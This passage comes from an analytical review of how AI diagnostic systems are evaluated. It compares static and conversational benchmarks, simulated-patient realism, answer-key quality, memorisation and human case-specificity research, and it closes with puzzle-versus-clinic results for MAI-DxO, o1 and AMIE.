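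o3 alone was right in 79% of cases when it had to request information through the gatekeeper, compared with a top-1 score of 60% in CPC-Bench. The most likely reason is that CPC-Bench supplies only the opening presentation, which ends before the decisive test, whereas the gatekeeper gives the result of that test to any system that orders it. o3's orders averaged $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. The grading rules and some of the cases also differ, so these two scores cannot show whether having to ask for information makes diagnosis harder. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model on the same evidence, supplied up front in one condition and only on request in the other.

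### The same evidence, given or requested

Ravenda and colleagues ran this comparison in November 2026 on their 1,000 NEJM cases. In the conversational version, the model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. It can question a simulated patient, who answers briefly in everyday language and volunteers nothing. It can also request examinations and tests from a second program, which returns the documented result or image, or reports that none is available. The model has at most 50 turns. In the static version, the same model gets one prompt containing the opening sentence, everything the simulated patient could have told it and every test result.

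The table shows how often each of seven models reached the right diagnosis, or at least the right category or mechanism of disease. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment in which the other models made diagnoses from conversations GLM 5.3 Flash conducted.

| Model | Full record | Had to ask | Loss in points | Using GLM's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
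| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |

Every model lost at least 24 points. The accuracy figures are generous because they include partly correct answers. On fully correct diagnoses alone, GLM scored 36.6% in conversation, and the three weakest models each scored less than 8%.

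The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Luna falling from first to third and Gemma rising from last to fifth. But the four strongest models with the full record were still the four strongest when they had to ask for information, and the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.79. On these cases, the static score separated strong models from weak ones but did not identify the model that performed best when it had to ask.

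The follow-up experiment suggests that poor questions lowered the weaker models' accuracy. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy when it could use GLM's conversations, recovering about 70% of what it had lost. GPT-6 Luna recovered only about a quarter of its loss and remained 27.6 points below its own score with the full record, though it did slightly better than GLM had with the same conversations.

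Ravenda and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to findings that even GLM never uncovered. That is probably part of the explanation, but the format also changes from a single organised prompt to a long exchange, and language models tend to do worse when the same instructions are spread over several turns. Testing a conversation that contained every finding in the record would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

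The losses also can't be subtracted from an ordinary puzzle score, because the models in this study started from an unusually high point. The full record included decisive results such as biopsies, which the usual tests on case conferences hold back. No doctors took part in the study. If doctors lose fewer points than the models when questioning a simulated patient through a keyboard, a model that beats them on the written case could do worse than them in conversation.

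The loss could be larger or smaller with ordinary patients. Ravenda and colleagues cite a 1975 study of outpatients to support the view that the patient's history alone settles most diagnoses. If so, good questioning would matter even more in a clinic than in a puzzle. On the other hand, any model is likely to ask the standard questions that identify a bladder infection, while the question that identifies Q fever is much easier to miss.

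Asking more questions does not reliably lead to a correct diagnosis. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and most models used slightly more turns and tests when they failed. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by more than 20 points.

### Stopping too early

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested how 32 models search for information in 20 difficult blood-cancer cases they wrote. Each case had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the models could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation. The score combined the diagnosis, the discussion of alternatives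 and the treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Several made just one or two requests in the third round before answering, although the genetic results that determine treatment became available in that round. Novice doctors often make the same mistake, which Braitsch and colleagues call search satisficing. It means ending a search as soon as a plausible explanation turns up.

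Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This does not prove that asking for more would have raised a model's score, because a better model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. The experiment with GLM's conversations is stronger evidence on that point because it changed the information and kept the model the same.

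The models also seemed slow to revise their diagnoses. Of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, about two-thirds were still not fully right by the third round. But about half of the 307 diagnoses that were right in the first round were also no longer marked fully right by the third, mostly because the answer key now required more detail. For example, a model that correctly identified acute myeloid leukaemia would get only partial credit if it left out the genetic subtype. Stricter marking therefore explains some of the apparent failure to revise.

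These problems were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. An automated grader rated 91% of the explanations as high quality on a scale designed for clinical reasoning. Models with better explanations tended to be more accurate, but a model can explain the findings it has very well and still be wrong because of a result it never requested. A doctor reading the explanation could not easily detect the error.

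### How realistic the simulated patients are

A model has to ask a simulated patient questions, but the simulation still leaves out much about a real patient. Real patients forget, contradict themselves and wander off the subject. They also react to what they hear. *MTDiag* cites research on consultations in which patients resisted or renegotiated the doctor's assessment. When a model in any of these simulations asks for a physical examination, it receives a description of what an experienced doctor heard or felt.

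The fullest debate about this is in the published peer review of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents MIRA, an AI agent that takes a history, orders tests and writes treatment plans inside a simulated hospital record system. The researchers tested it on more than 500 real emergency department cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, with a second AI agent playing the patient, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Because these cases were not journal puzzles, the study might seem to avoid the problems of published case records.

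One reviewer objected that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian". It drew on a summary that a doctor had written after the event, so it would describe its symptoms more clearly and logically than a sick person would. Ferber and colleagues replied that the simulated patient was given only the history of the present illness from that summary. They checked 933 conversations and found none in which it revealed the diagnosis early. When they reworded questions from the conversations, the content of the answers stayed the same 99.4% of the time.

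These checks show that the simulated patient did not give the answer away, but they do little to answer the reviewer's objection, because a patient whose account stays the same 99.4% of the time gives an unusually good history. Two other parts of the reply are more convincing. MIRA did no worse when the simulated patient was very anxious, was convinced of having cancer or had trouble with the language. The ten physicians in the study also questioned the same simulated patient, so its clarity should have helped them too. That makes the comparison between MIRA and the physicians more believable, but it does not show what accuracy a hospital should expect with real patients.

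The reviewers also disliked that the simulation returned "N/A" for tests the real patient never had. Ferber and colleagues defended this as safer than inventing a result. To invent a realistic one, a model would need to understand how a patient's illnesses and drugs affect one another, and one patient in the study was taking 26 drugs. A small mistake could distort every later decision.

Microsoft's researchers had rejected that option because it reveals which tests the real doctors ordered, and Hx2Dx has the same weakness. Old records cannot solve this problem because they contain only the results of tests that doctors chose to order, and a system that would have ordered different tests needs results that do not exist.

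### Who decides the right answer

Published puzzle cases have more reliable reference diagnoses than almost anything in routine records. The reference diagnosis is the answer graders use to mark a system, and in a published case it usually rests on decisive evidence such as a biopsy. That evidence is just as accurate when the system knows more than the graders.

An expert panel, by contrast, reads each case and agrees on a diagnosis. If the panel is right about 90% of patients, a perfect system would score only 90%, because graders would mark it wrong wherever the panel was wrong. A system that made the same mistakes as the panel would score 100%. A system that was right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the panel's, would score about 86%. This hardly mattered while systems were much worse than doctors, but once they are as good or better, scoring them against a panel can no longer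 distinguish an improvement from an error.

Even when a case has a confirmed diagnosis, marking an answer requires deciding whether it names the same disease, but this is much easier than making the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues had physicians re-mark 112 answers that their automated grader had marked. The physicians disagreed with the grader on five answers, and thought its marks were too strict on four of those.

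Routine practice rarely provides answers of this quality. Most people with a cough or a sore back get better before anyone proves the cause, and it would be wrong to biopsy them just for an evaluation, so researchers have to use weaker evidence of the diagnosis. Discharge codes are plentiful and cheap to collect, but hospitals use them partly for billing. A doctor who reviews the chart can correct some coding errors but cannot recover a finding that nobody looked for. Using a panel of doctors reduces individual mistakes, but not the ones its members share.

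MIRA's reviewers objected to using the discharge diagnosis as its answer key. One pointed out that this diagnosis could depend on information that arrived after the patient had left the emergency department. Ferber and colleagues agreed that discharge codes can reflect billing and that early diagnoses can be wrong. They had therefore relied on both, and had excluded patients whose admission diagnosis was completely different from the final one. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but the exclusion also removes patients whose doctors were wrong at first, who would benefit most from a better diagnostician.

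The main test was also limited to patients who had one of eight diagnoses, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. It included only those who needed admission to hospital, because the database has too little detail about people who went home. Physicians who already knew the recorded diagnosis then checked whether a doctor could have reached it from the first day's information. They reviewed 600 cases and dropped 26 because essential data were missing.

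A reviewer complained that Ferber and colleagues had removed the ambiguous cases. The researchers replied that they had removed only cases that lacked the necessary evidence and had kept patients with vague complaints. Both were partly right, because the study kept patients with vague symptoms but excluded those whose diagnosis became clear only days later. The remaining cases had a definite answer that a reader could find, much like the journal's own cases, even though they came from an ordinary emergency department.

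The reviewers also asked for an independent panel to diagnose a sample of the patients from the initial information. Ferber and colleagues instead had one experienced physician examine 90 cases, and the physician agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all of them. If the 90 are typical of the set, this physician would probably dispute fewer than about 4% of its diagnoses. That is reassuring about these patients, but it is much weaker evidence about emergency patients in general, because the earlier selection had removed the ones most likely to cause disagreement.

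A weaker answer key may have affected the results of a study of patients with unexplained illnesses. Buckley and colleagues built a system called Dr. CaBot, which writes a case discussion in the style of an NEJM expert, and gave it referral letters for 72 patients whose doctors had sought help from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme. The network had evaluated and diagnosed 26 of the patients, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 50% of them. For the other 46, the only answer was the network's best hypothesis from reading the records, and CaBot's answers included that hypothesis for 72% of them.

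The difference could be due to chance, since the groups are small. But one would also expect it if CaBot and the human reviewers sometimes drew the same wrong conclusion from the same records. Some letters may also have made the task too easy. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named it in 31%.

There is a trade-off between how certain the reference diagnoses are and how wide a range of patients an evaluation covers. The strictest proof of a diagnosis is available mainly for people whose illness was serious or strange enough to justify the tests. An evaluation that includes other patients has to use some uncertain diagnoses as reference answers, and the more capable the system, the more these distort its score.

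### Whether the models already know the cases

A model's training data might also include a published case and its answer. The NEJM's paywall does not rule this out, and summaries of well-known cases may appear elsewhere.

The usual check is to compare a model's performance on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Buckley's team found similar performance on both. Nori and colleagues set aside their 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, most of which were published after the cutoffs of the models they reported on. They hid these cases from their own developers until the design was final, so that nobody could tune the system to them. The AI systems did at least as well on the recent cases as on the older ones.

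The scores on recent cases are good evidence against memory as the main source of the models' accuracy, though this check could miss a small effect. With 56 cases, a system whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score from 70% to 90%. The recent cases may also have been easier, which would hide some of the advantage that memory gave on the older ones. The check also has to be repeated with new cases for newer models, because their cutoffs are later and a case that was unseen in 2025 may be in the training data of a model released in 2026.

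Memory of published cases could also affect the comparison between reading a full record and asking questions. The cases in Hx2Dx date from 1992 to June 2026, and Ravenda and colleagues did not report separate results for the newest ones. They note that a model in conversation never sees the full case, so it has less to recognise. Memory would therefore raise scores with the full record more than scores in conversation. Some of the 25 to 37 points that the models lost in conversation might then reflect reduced recognition rather than poor questioning. Results by year of publication would help to settle this.

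Hospital records can also end up in a model's training data. The MIMIC-IV records date from 2008 to 2019, and one of MIRA's reviewers noted that GPT-4o, the model behind the agent, could have trained on them. Ferber and colleagues thought this unlikely, because researchers must register and sign an agreement to get the data, but they accepted that their results might be an upper bound. Researchers can rule out memorisation more surely by recording a system's diagnosis while the patient's doctors are still uncertain and marking it when the decisive result comes back, because the model cannot have trained on a result that did not yet exist.

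## Whether written cases predict how doctors practise

Medical schools and licensing boards have judged doctors by written cases for decades, and researchers have compared the results with what doctors do for patients. Although these studies weren't designed with AI in mind, they test whether performance on written cases carries over to practice, as a hospital assumes when it relies on an AI's puzzle score. The earliest studies examined the narrower question of whether a doctor who solves one case will also solve the next.

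### From one case to another

In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced clinicians and students work through cases with actors playing the patients. They hoped to find a general skill of clinical reasoning, but Norman (2005) reports in *Research in clinical reasoning* that novices and experts worked in much the same way, thinking of several diagnoses within minutes and then gathering facts to confirm or reject them. The experts just had better first ideas. Success on one problem poorly predicted success on a second, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

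Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published the Michigan work as a book in 1978. According to *Clinical competence* (2007), Elstein called the finding "case specificity", and it shifted attention from general problem-solving skill to knowledge of particular subjects. By 1985 Christine McGuire, a specialist in medical assessment, was complaining that examiners were still looking for a general ability despite "a mind-numbing torrent of studies", according to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*.

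The practical consequence is that a test needs many cases. Examiners measure how repeatable a set of scores is by its reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, and van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, give 0.80 as the usual minimum. If results on any two cases have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of a test with n cases:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

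A test needs ten cases to reach a reliability of 0.80 if scores on different cases correlate at 0.3, and 36 if they correlate at 0.1. Long cases quickly use up the testing time. In one study that van der Vleuten and Schuwirth cite, an hour of elaborate paper simulations had a reliability of 0.36, and it took eight hours to reach 0.82. *The assessment of professional competence*, a later review by van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), summarises the lesson as "one measure is no measure."

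Large AI test sets contain enough cases to produce reliable scores. Even if the correlation between cases were only 0.1, the 377 conferences in CPC-Bench would give a reliability of about 0.98, compared with 0.69 for a set of 20 cases. But this only means that the scores would generalise to other NEJM conferences, not to routine complaints such as sore throats.

Case specificity is also easy to over-interpret. Suppose half of all doctors solve 50% of cases and the other half solve 90%, whatever the disease. Their ability is completely general, yet the correlation between any two cases, each marked right or wrong, is only 0.19, because a single answer is weak evidence of a doctor's ability. In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus ask whether case specificity is partly an artefact of imprecise measurement.

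Gaps in subject knowledge don't fully explain why performance varies from case to case. In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving* (1985), Norman, Tugwell and colleagues gave residents and students simulated patients, with some problems presented twice. Three of the four performance scores correlated weakly even between two presentations of the same problem, and none of the four was related to scores on multiple-choice questions about the same diagnoses. *How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analysed exams of about 35 written cases each, taken by 6,342 graduating Canadian medical students. About 80% of the error in their scores came from differences between questions on the same case, so a student could easily get one question about a patient right and the next one wrong.

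Irrelevant details explain some of this inconsistency. Norman describes an experiment in which residents read heart tracings after studying a series of examples. When a new patient's age and occupation matched those of an earlier patient with a different diagnosis, their accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. Language models also did worse when Wu and colleagues added details that had no bearing on the right advice.

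Alaa and colleagues found that GPT-4's success on an exam question barely predicted its success with a real patient who had the same disease. The 1985 study found much the same weak link in residents and students. This is probably partly because a single answer is weak evidence about any test-taker, human or machine.

Averages over many cases are more informative. Van der Vleuten and colleagues report that once tests include enough cases, scores from different formats tend to agree, and that written tests predict to a large extent how well people do in practical exams with actors as patients. This supports written tests in general but is weaker evidence for puzzle cases, because medical exams in every format cover roughly the same curriculum, while case conferences cover a small and unusual part of it.

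### On paper and in the consulting room

Doctors know they are being assessed in a practical exam, so to see what they do on a normal working day, researchers send trained actors to clinics unannounced. Each actor describes an invented illness and, straight after the visit, records what the doctor did (UCSF, 2004). The researchers can then give the doctor a vignette, a short written case describing the same patient, and mark the visit and the written answers against the same criteria.

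*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) compared 20 doctors' scores on written cases with their scores when actors played the patients, using eight cases of common outpatient conditions. Peabody, Luck and colleagues repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004). In both studies, the doctors scored about five points lower on the written cases than with the actors.

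Research in India and China found a much larger difference, in the opposite direction. Some weeks after an actor posing as a patient with tuberculosis symptoms had visited health providers, field workers asked the same providers how they would treat an identical patient. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that providers in Delhi said they would order a chest X-ray or sputum test far more often than they had for the actor. They had also given the actor more unnecessary medicines than they said they would. Researchers call this shortfall in practice the "know-do gap". *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* found a similar gap among village and township doctors.

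| Setting | Measure | On paper | With actors | Paper minus practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 20 doctors | Share of care criteria met | 71.0% | 76.2% | −5 points |
| US, 116 doctors | Share of care criteria met | 68% | 73% | −5 points |
| Rural China | Tuberculosis cases managed correctly | 81% | 36% | +45 points |
| Delhi | Use of X-ray or sputum test | – | – | +62 points |

Written scores can be higher or lower than practice scores, depending on the setting and on what the researchers count, so no single correction converts one into the other. The US studies averaged many small steps, some of which a doctor may do from habit without thinking to write them down. The Delhi figure concerns one decisive step that takes time and money. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice*, a study of Ethiopian health workers, found differences in both directions. For pneumonia,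 76% named cough or fast breathing as a sign but only 47% asked about it. For diarrhoea, 32% mentioned blood in the stool and 43% checked for it, though that difference could be due to chance.

The US results are the best evidence that a written case can stand in for a visit, but the close agreement is between averages, which can match even if the doctors who do best on paper are not the ones who do best in the clinic. Peabody and colleagues report that vignettes seem to capture the range of quality among doctors at a site, which is encouraging but doesn't show that vignettes rank individual doctors correctly. The vignettes also covered common conditions and gave credit for history-taking and examination, which the usual puzzle test leaves out.

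Meeting the criteria for good care is also different from making the right diagnosis. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports that when actors described diabetes to 97 providers in rural China, the providers completed only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations, yet about 80% of the diagnoses they gave were correct. A checklist score would have been a poor guide to their diagnostic accuracy here, though diabetes is fairly easy to recognise.

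Written cases can also change what doctors order. In *Simulated patients in general practice*, Rethans and van Boven (1987) sent actors with symptoms of a urinary infection to 48 general practitioners, then sent the same doctors a written version of the case two months later. Overall scores were similar, but the doctors took significantly more unnecessary actions on paper, where an unnecessary test has no consequences. Studies that compare how many tests doctors and AI systems order in a written simulation may therefore overstate how many the doctors would order in their own clinics.

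In both US studies, medical charts were a less accurate measure of how doctors practised than vignettes were. According to the charts, the doctors met 65.6% of the criteria in the first study and 63% in the second, about ten percentage points less than the actors had observed. An evaluation that compares an AI system with the care recorded in charts will therefore tend to make the doctors look worse than they were.

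### Exam scores and patients' outcomes

The most favourable evidence for written tests comes from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies US internists. *Association Between Primary Care Physician Diagnostic Knowledge And Death* (2021) compared 1,410 general internists using only their answers to exam questions about diagnosis. It tracked patients for 90 days after 48,632 visits for new problems, such as dizziness, that can be caused by a dangerous disease such as a stroke. On average, the patient died within 90 days of 7 in every 1,000 visits. After adjustment for differences between patients and practices, doctors in the top third of scores had 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits than doctors in the bottom third (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0). Their patients also had fewer related hospital admissions and emergency visits.

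Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, found a similar link in hospitals. They studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 admissions, comparing doctors within the same hospital. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 admissions. By 30 days the relative difference was 3.5%, but because more patients had died by then, this was still about three deaths per 1,000. Exam scores were not associated with length of stay or readmission within 30 days.

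In the same study, supervisors rated each trainee's competence, including medical knowledge, at the end of residency. Those ratings had no association with any of the outcomes. The written test measured something relevant to patients' survival that the ratings did not, even though the supervisors had worked with the doctors.

ABIM (2025) reports another 8% difference in seven-day mortality, this time among patients of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took its newer quarterly assessment. That test is open-book, so the link between scores and mortality doesn't depend on doctors recalling facts unaided. But the study compared scores with outcomes from the two years before the doctors began the assessment, so it doesn't show that scores predict later outcomes.

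These studies are large and their results are consistent, but Bradley Gray, who led them, works for the board whose exams they support. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013), an earlier review from outside the board, found no strong support for the assumption that certified internists have better patient outcomes. However, it examined whether doctors were certified rather than how well they scored on the exam, and it predates the newer results. A more serious limitation is that exam scores were not randomly assigned. Doctors who score well may also be more careful, have trained at better hospitals or follow up test results more reliably, and any of these could save lives.

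### What carries over to a model

Doctors with high exam scores could have better patient outcomes for two reasons. Their knowledge may help patients directly, as when a doctor tests a farmer for Q fever because she knows it can infect heart valves. Or the scores may be a sign of some other trait that helps patients, such as diligence. The benefit of knowledge could carry over to an AI system, provided someone acts on its advice. But if the scores only reflect a trait like diligence, they give no reason to expect a high-scoring model to help patients, because a model does not acquire its medical knowledge by being conscientious.

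Gray and colleagues found no association with supervisors' ratings, which slightly favours the first explanation. If diligence accounted for the link, supervisors who had watched the doctors at work would probably have noticed which ones were diligent. But this is weak evidence about diligence, because supervisors may be reluctant to give low ratings and the study sorted the ratings into only three levels.

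*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues more generally that a language model's score on a human test has no established meaning until someone validates the test again on models. Developers of a human test check, on a sample of people, how strongly each question reflects the ability they want to measure. A model isn't part of the population they sampled, so the same questions may reflect something different in it. The ability itself may not carry over to models, because in humans it depends on having a body and a social life.

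That conclusion is right about what developers can assume, but a test can still predict a model's performance even if the model reaches its answers in an entirely different way from a doctor. The objection does rule out using evidence about doctors to support claims about models, for example by citing the lower mortality among patients of high-scoring internists as a reason to trust a high-scoring model. Using that evidence to support puzzle scores would be even less justified, because the board exam mostly covers conditions that internists see in practice. These studies did not relate doctors' scores on case conferences to their patients' outcomes.

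The gap between what doctors know and what they do might favour AI, because a model does not tire and can assess the last patient of the day as thoroughly as the first. The providers in Delhi and China had shown on paper that they knew what to do, so ignorance explains little of their shortfall. Rethans and colleagues' Cambridge Model, a framework for assessing doctors, treats performance as the product of competence, personal influences such as health, and system influences such as facilities and practice time. Interruptions, frustrated patients and language barriers can also change how accurately doctors reason, according to *Effects of live and video simulation on clinical reasoning performance and reflection*.

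The models that Ravenda and colleagues tested also did much worse when they had to ask for findings, though neither fatigue nor a full waiting room could explain it. Longer conversations did not reliably help. The people using a system can also lack time or patience, since a patient in pain may not answer 50 questions and a doctor with ten minutes may not read the replies.

Case specificity also has different consequences when many clinics use the same model. Doctors at a large clinic tend to miss different things, so a colleague may recognise what the first doctor missed. A model that regularly overlooks one presentation of a disease can repeat the mistake in every clinic that uses it. Its average score could be excellent and highly reliable without revealing the problem.

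In one respect, though, a hospital needs written tests less for a model than for a doctor. The doctors in Gray and colleagues' study had an average of about 66 admissions each, and two or three of those patients would have died within a week. That is far too few deaths to judge one doctor by results, so an exam score is a valuable substitute. A model can work through the notes of thousands of recent patients in a day, so the hospital can measure its diagnostic accuracy on those patients directly.

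## Systems tested on both puzzle cases and ordinary patients

The most direct way to test the predictive value of puzzle scores is to give the same AI system both puzzle cases and ordinary ones. Microsoft has done this with MAI-DxO. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital, have done almost the same with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. Google's clinic trial of its medical chatbot, AMIE, included no puzzle cases, but CPC-Bench has a puzzle score for the model that AMIE ran on in the trial. These results allow at least a rough check of whether puzzle scores predict a system's accuracy, its rank among other systems and its performance relative to doctors.

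### Who the ordinary patients were

Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the researchers tested the system on the 304 NEJM conferences and on 325 emergency department visits from MIMIC-IV-ED, which belongs to the same family of hospital records that MIRA's cases came from. In both sets, the system had to request findings from a gatekeeper program, as in Microsoft's 2025 study.

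All 325 patients had been admitted from the emergency department. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the full collection has 488 records, of which Microsoft kept 163 for development. Each record had to include an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and the collection excludes patients who went directly to intensive care.

For *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians each used the hospital's unstructured notes to list possible diagnoses at three points: at triage, after an emergency doctor's first evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The preprint included 79 emergency cases, and the final version, published in *Science* in April 2026, included 76, according to eWeek's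 *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*. Every case had an admission stage, so the study could not include patients whom the department sent home.

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) was tested on patients who were much less ill. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited people who had booked urgent appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. Each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, while a physician watched for safety problems. AMIE asked about the complaint and then presented possible diagnoses, and the clinician received a transcript and summary before the visit. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that 114 people enrolled and 98 completed both the conversation and the appointment.

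| | MAI-DxO | o1 | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle cases | 304 | 143 (o1-preview, an earlier version) | None in this trial, but its base model took CPC-Bench |
| Ordinary patients | 325 emergency patients | 76 emergency patients | 98 clinic patients |
| Source of information | Answers from a gatekeeper program | Hospital notes at three stages | Its own conversation with the patient |
| Patients missing | Those sent home or taken directly to intensive care | Those sent home | Emergencies, known pregnancies, mental health problems, people with several complaints |

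Neither emergency study covers patients who go home, who make up most of an emergency department's work. If a third of a department's patients are admitted and a system diagnoses 80% of them correctly, its accuracy across all patients could be anywhere from 27% to 93%, depending on its accuracy for the rest.

AMIE's patients fill part of this gap, but clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. So two of the studies tested systems on patients ill enough to stay in hospital, and the third used patients well enough to wait for an appointment. A real waiting room contains both groups, and none of these systems had to diagnose patients from such a mixture.

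All three groups of ordinary patients also come from a single academic centre, Beth Israel Deaconess, which is the source of the MIMIC-IV records. It is in the same city as the hospital that supplies the NEJM cases. A system could do well there and worse at a hospital where patients have different diseases or the notes are briefer.

### How far accuracy changed

MAI-DxO is a way of running an existing language model, and Microsoft tried it with models from several companies. Accounts from Inc. Russia and Punto Informatico (*Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*) give results for some of those models with and without MAI-DxO. Both closely match UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, so they should probably count as one source. The table combines their figures with the nearest equivalents from the other two studies.

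| System | Puzzle cases | Ordinary patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, main result | 83.2% | 80.3% | −3 |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | Almost 87% | About 85% | About −2 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | About 85% | About +13 |
| o1-preview on puzzles, o1 at admission | 88.6% | 79.7% | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles, AMIE in the clinic | 78% (first ten diagnoses) | 90% (first seven) | +12 |

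MAI-DxO's puzzle score was close to its accuracy on admitted emergency patients. With about 300 cases in each set, the true change from puzzles to patients could be anything from a fall of nine points to a rise of three. But GPT-5.5, used on its own, scored 13 points higher on the patients than on the puzzles. The invented systems A and B differed in the same way. In both comparisons, checking only one system would have given a misleading impression of how well puzzle scores predict accuracy on patients in general.

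Even the close match for MAI-DxO may be partly luck, because the emergency cases differ from the puzzles in two ways that could cancel out. They were easier, at least for doctors, who scored 11 points higher on them, but their answer key was less reliable. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong as often, roughly 15% of the answers in the set are still wrong, and a perfect system would score about 85%. MAI-DxO's score of 80% would then mean it was right about 94% of the time, assuming it never made the same mistake as the answer key.

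That estimate is rough because the clinicians may have chosen to review the most doubtful cases, and some of their corrections may have been too slight to change a mark. It still shows that a score can stay the same when accuracy changes substantially.

The o1 results are harder to compare because the researchers scored the puzzles and the emergency department cases differently. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the 143 puzzles and ranked it first in 52%. For the emergency department cases, the researchers counted a list as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it (a Bond score of 4 or 5). When Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues applied this looser rule to 70 of the puzzles, o1-preview scored 88.6%.

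The choice of rule makes a noticeable difference. In Kanjee and colleagues' study, GPT-4's lists included the confirmed diagnosis in 64% of the same 70 cases. Under the looser rule, it scored 73%.

Under the looser rule, o1 did worse on ordinary patients than its predecessor had done on puzzle cases, 88.6% of which the predecessor got right. The published version reports that o1 was right about 67.1% of the patients at triage. The preprint gives 69.6% after the emergency doctor's evaluation and 79.7% at admission. Admission is the fairest stage to compare with a case conference, because by then doctors have examined the patient and the first test results are back. The difference between 88.6% and 79.7% could still be due to chance, since there were only 70 puzzle cases and 79 patients.

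If the fall is real, it has at least two plausible causes. Hospital notes are messier than journal case reports, and models do worse when a case contains irrelevant detail. Having memorized published cases may also have raised the puzzle score a little. o1-preview scored 79.8% on cases published before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

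AMIE showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on ordinary patients than its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did on puzzle cases. AMIE's first seven suggestions included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis in 78% of CPC-Bench cases. Google's researchers gave the model no extra medical training but built a system around it that tracks the patient's story, the leading diagnoses and the questions still to ask. AMIE's higher score from a shorter list seems to be clear evidence that ordinary patients are easier to diagnose.

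Ordinary patients are probably easier to diagnose than those in case conferences, but including the right diagnosis in a list of seven is a weak test in a clinic. Suppose the seven most common causes of a cough account for 85% of the patients who come in with one. Giving the same seven diagnoses for every patient with a cough would then score 85%. This wouldn't work for case conferences, where thousands of different diagnoses are possible. Shorter lists are more informative about AMIE. Its first three suggestions included the final diagnosis for 75% of patients, and its first suggestion matched it for 56%. With 98 patients, the 56% figure could easily be as low as 46% or as high as 66%, a range that includes o3's 60% on the conferences.

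Another weakness of the clinic's answer key is that AMIE's suggestions could have influenced it, which isn't true of the pathologist's verdict in a case conference. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, and the clinicians who wrote in those charts had access to AMIE's suggestions. Clinicians returned a questionnaire for 60 of the 98 visits. They had read AMIE's report before 44 of those visits, and in 25 cases they thought it might have changed what they did. If a clinician was undecided between two common explanations and wrote down the one AMIE had listed, the chart would count as confirmation of AMIE's answer.

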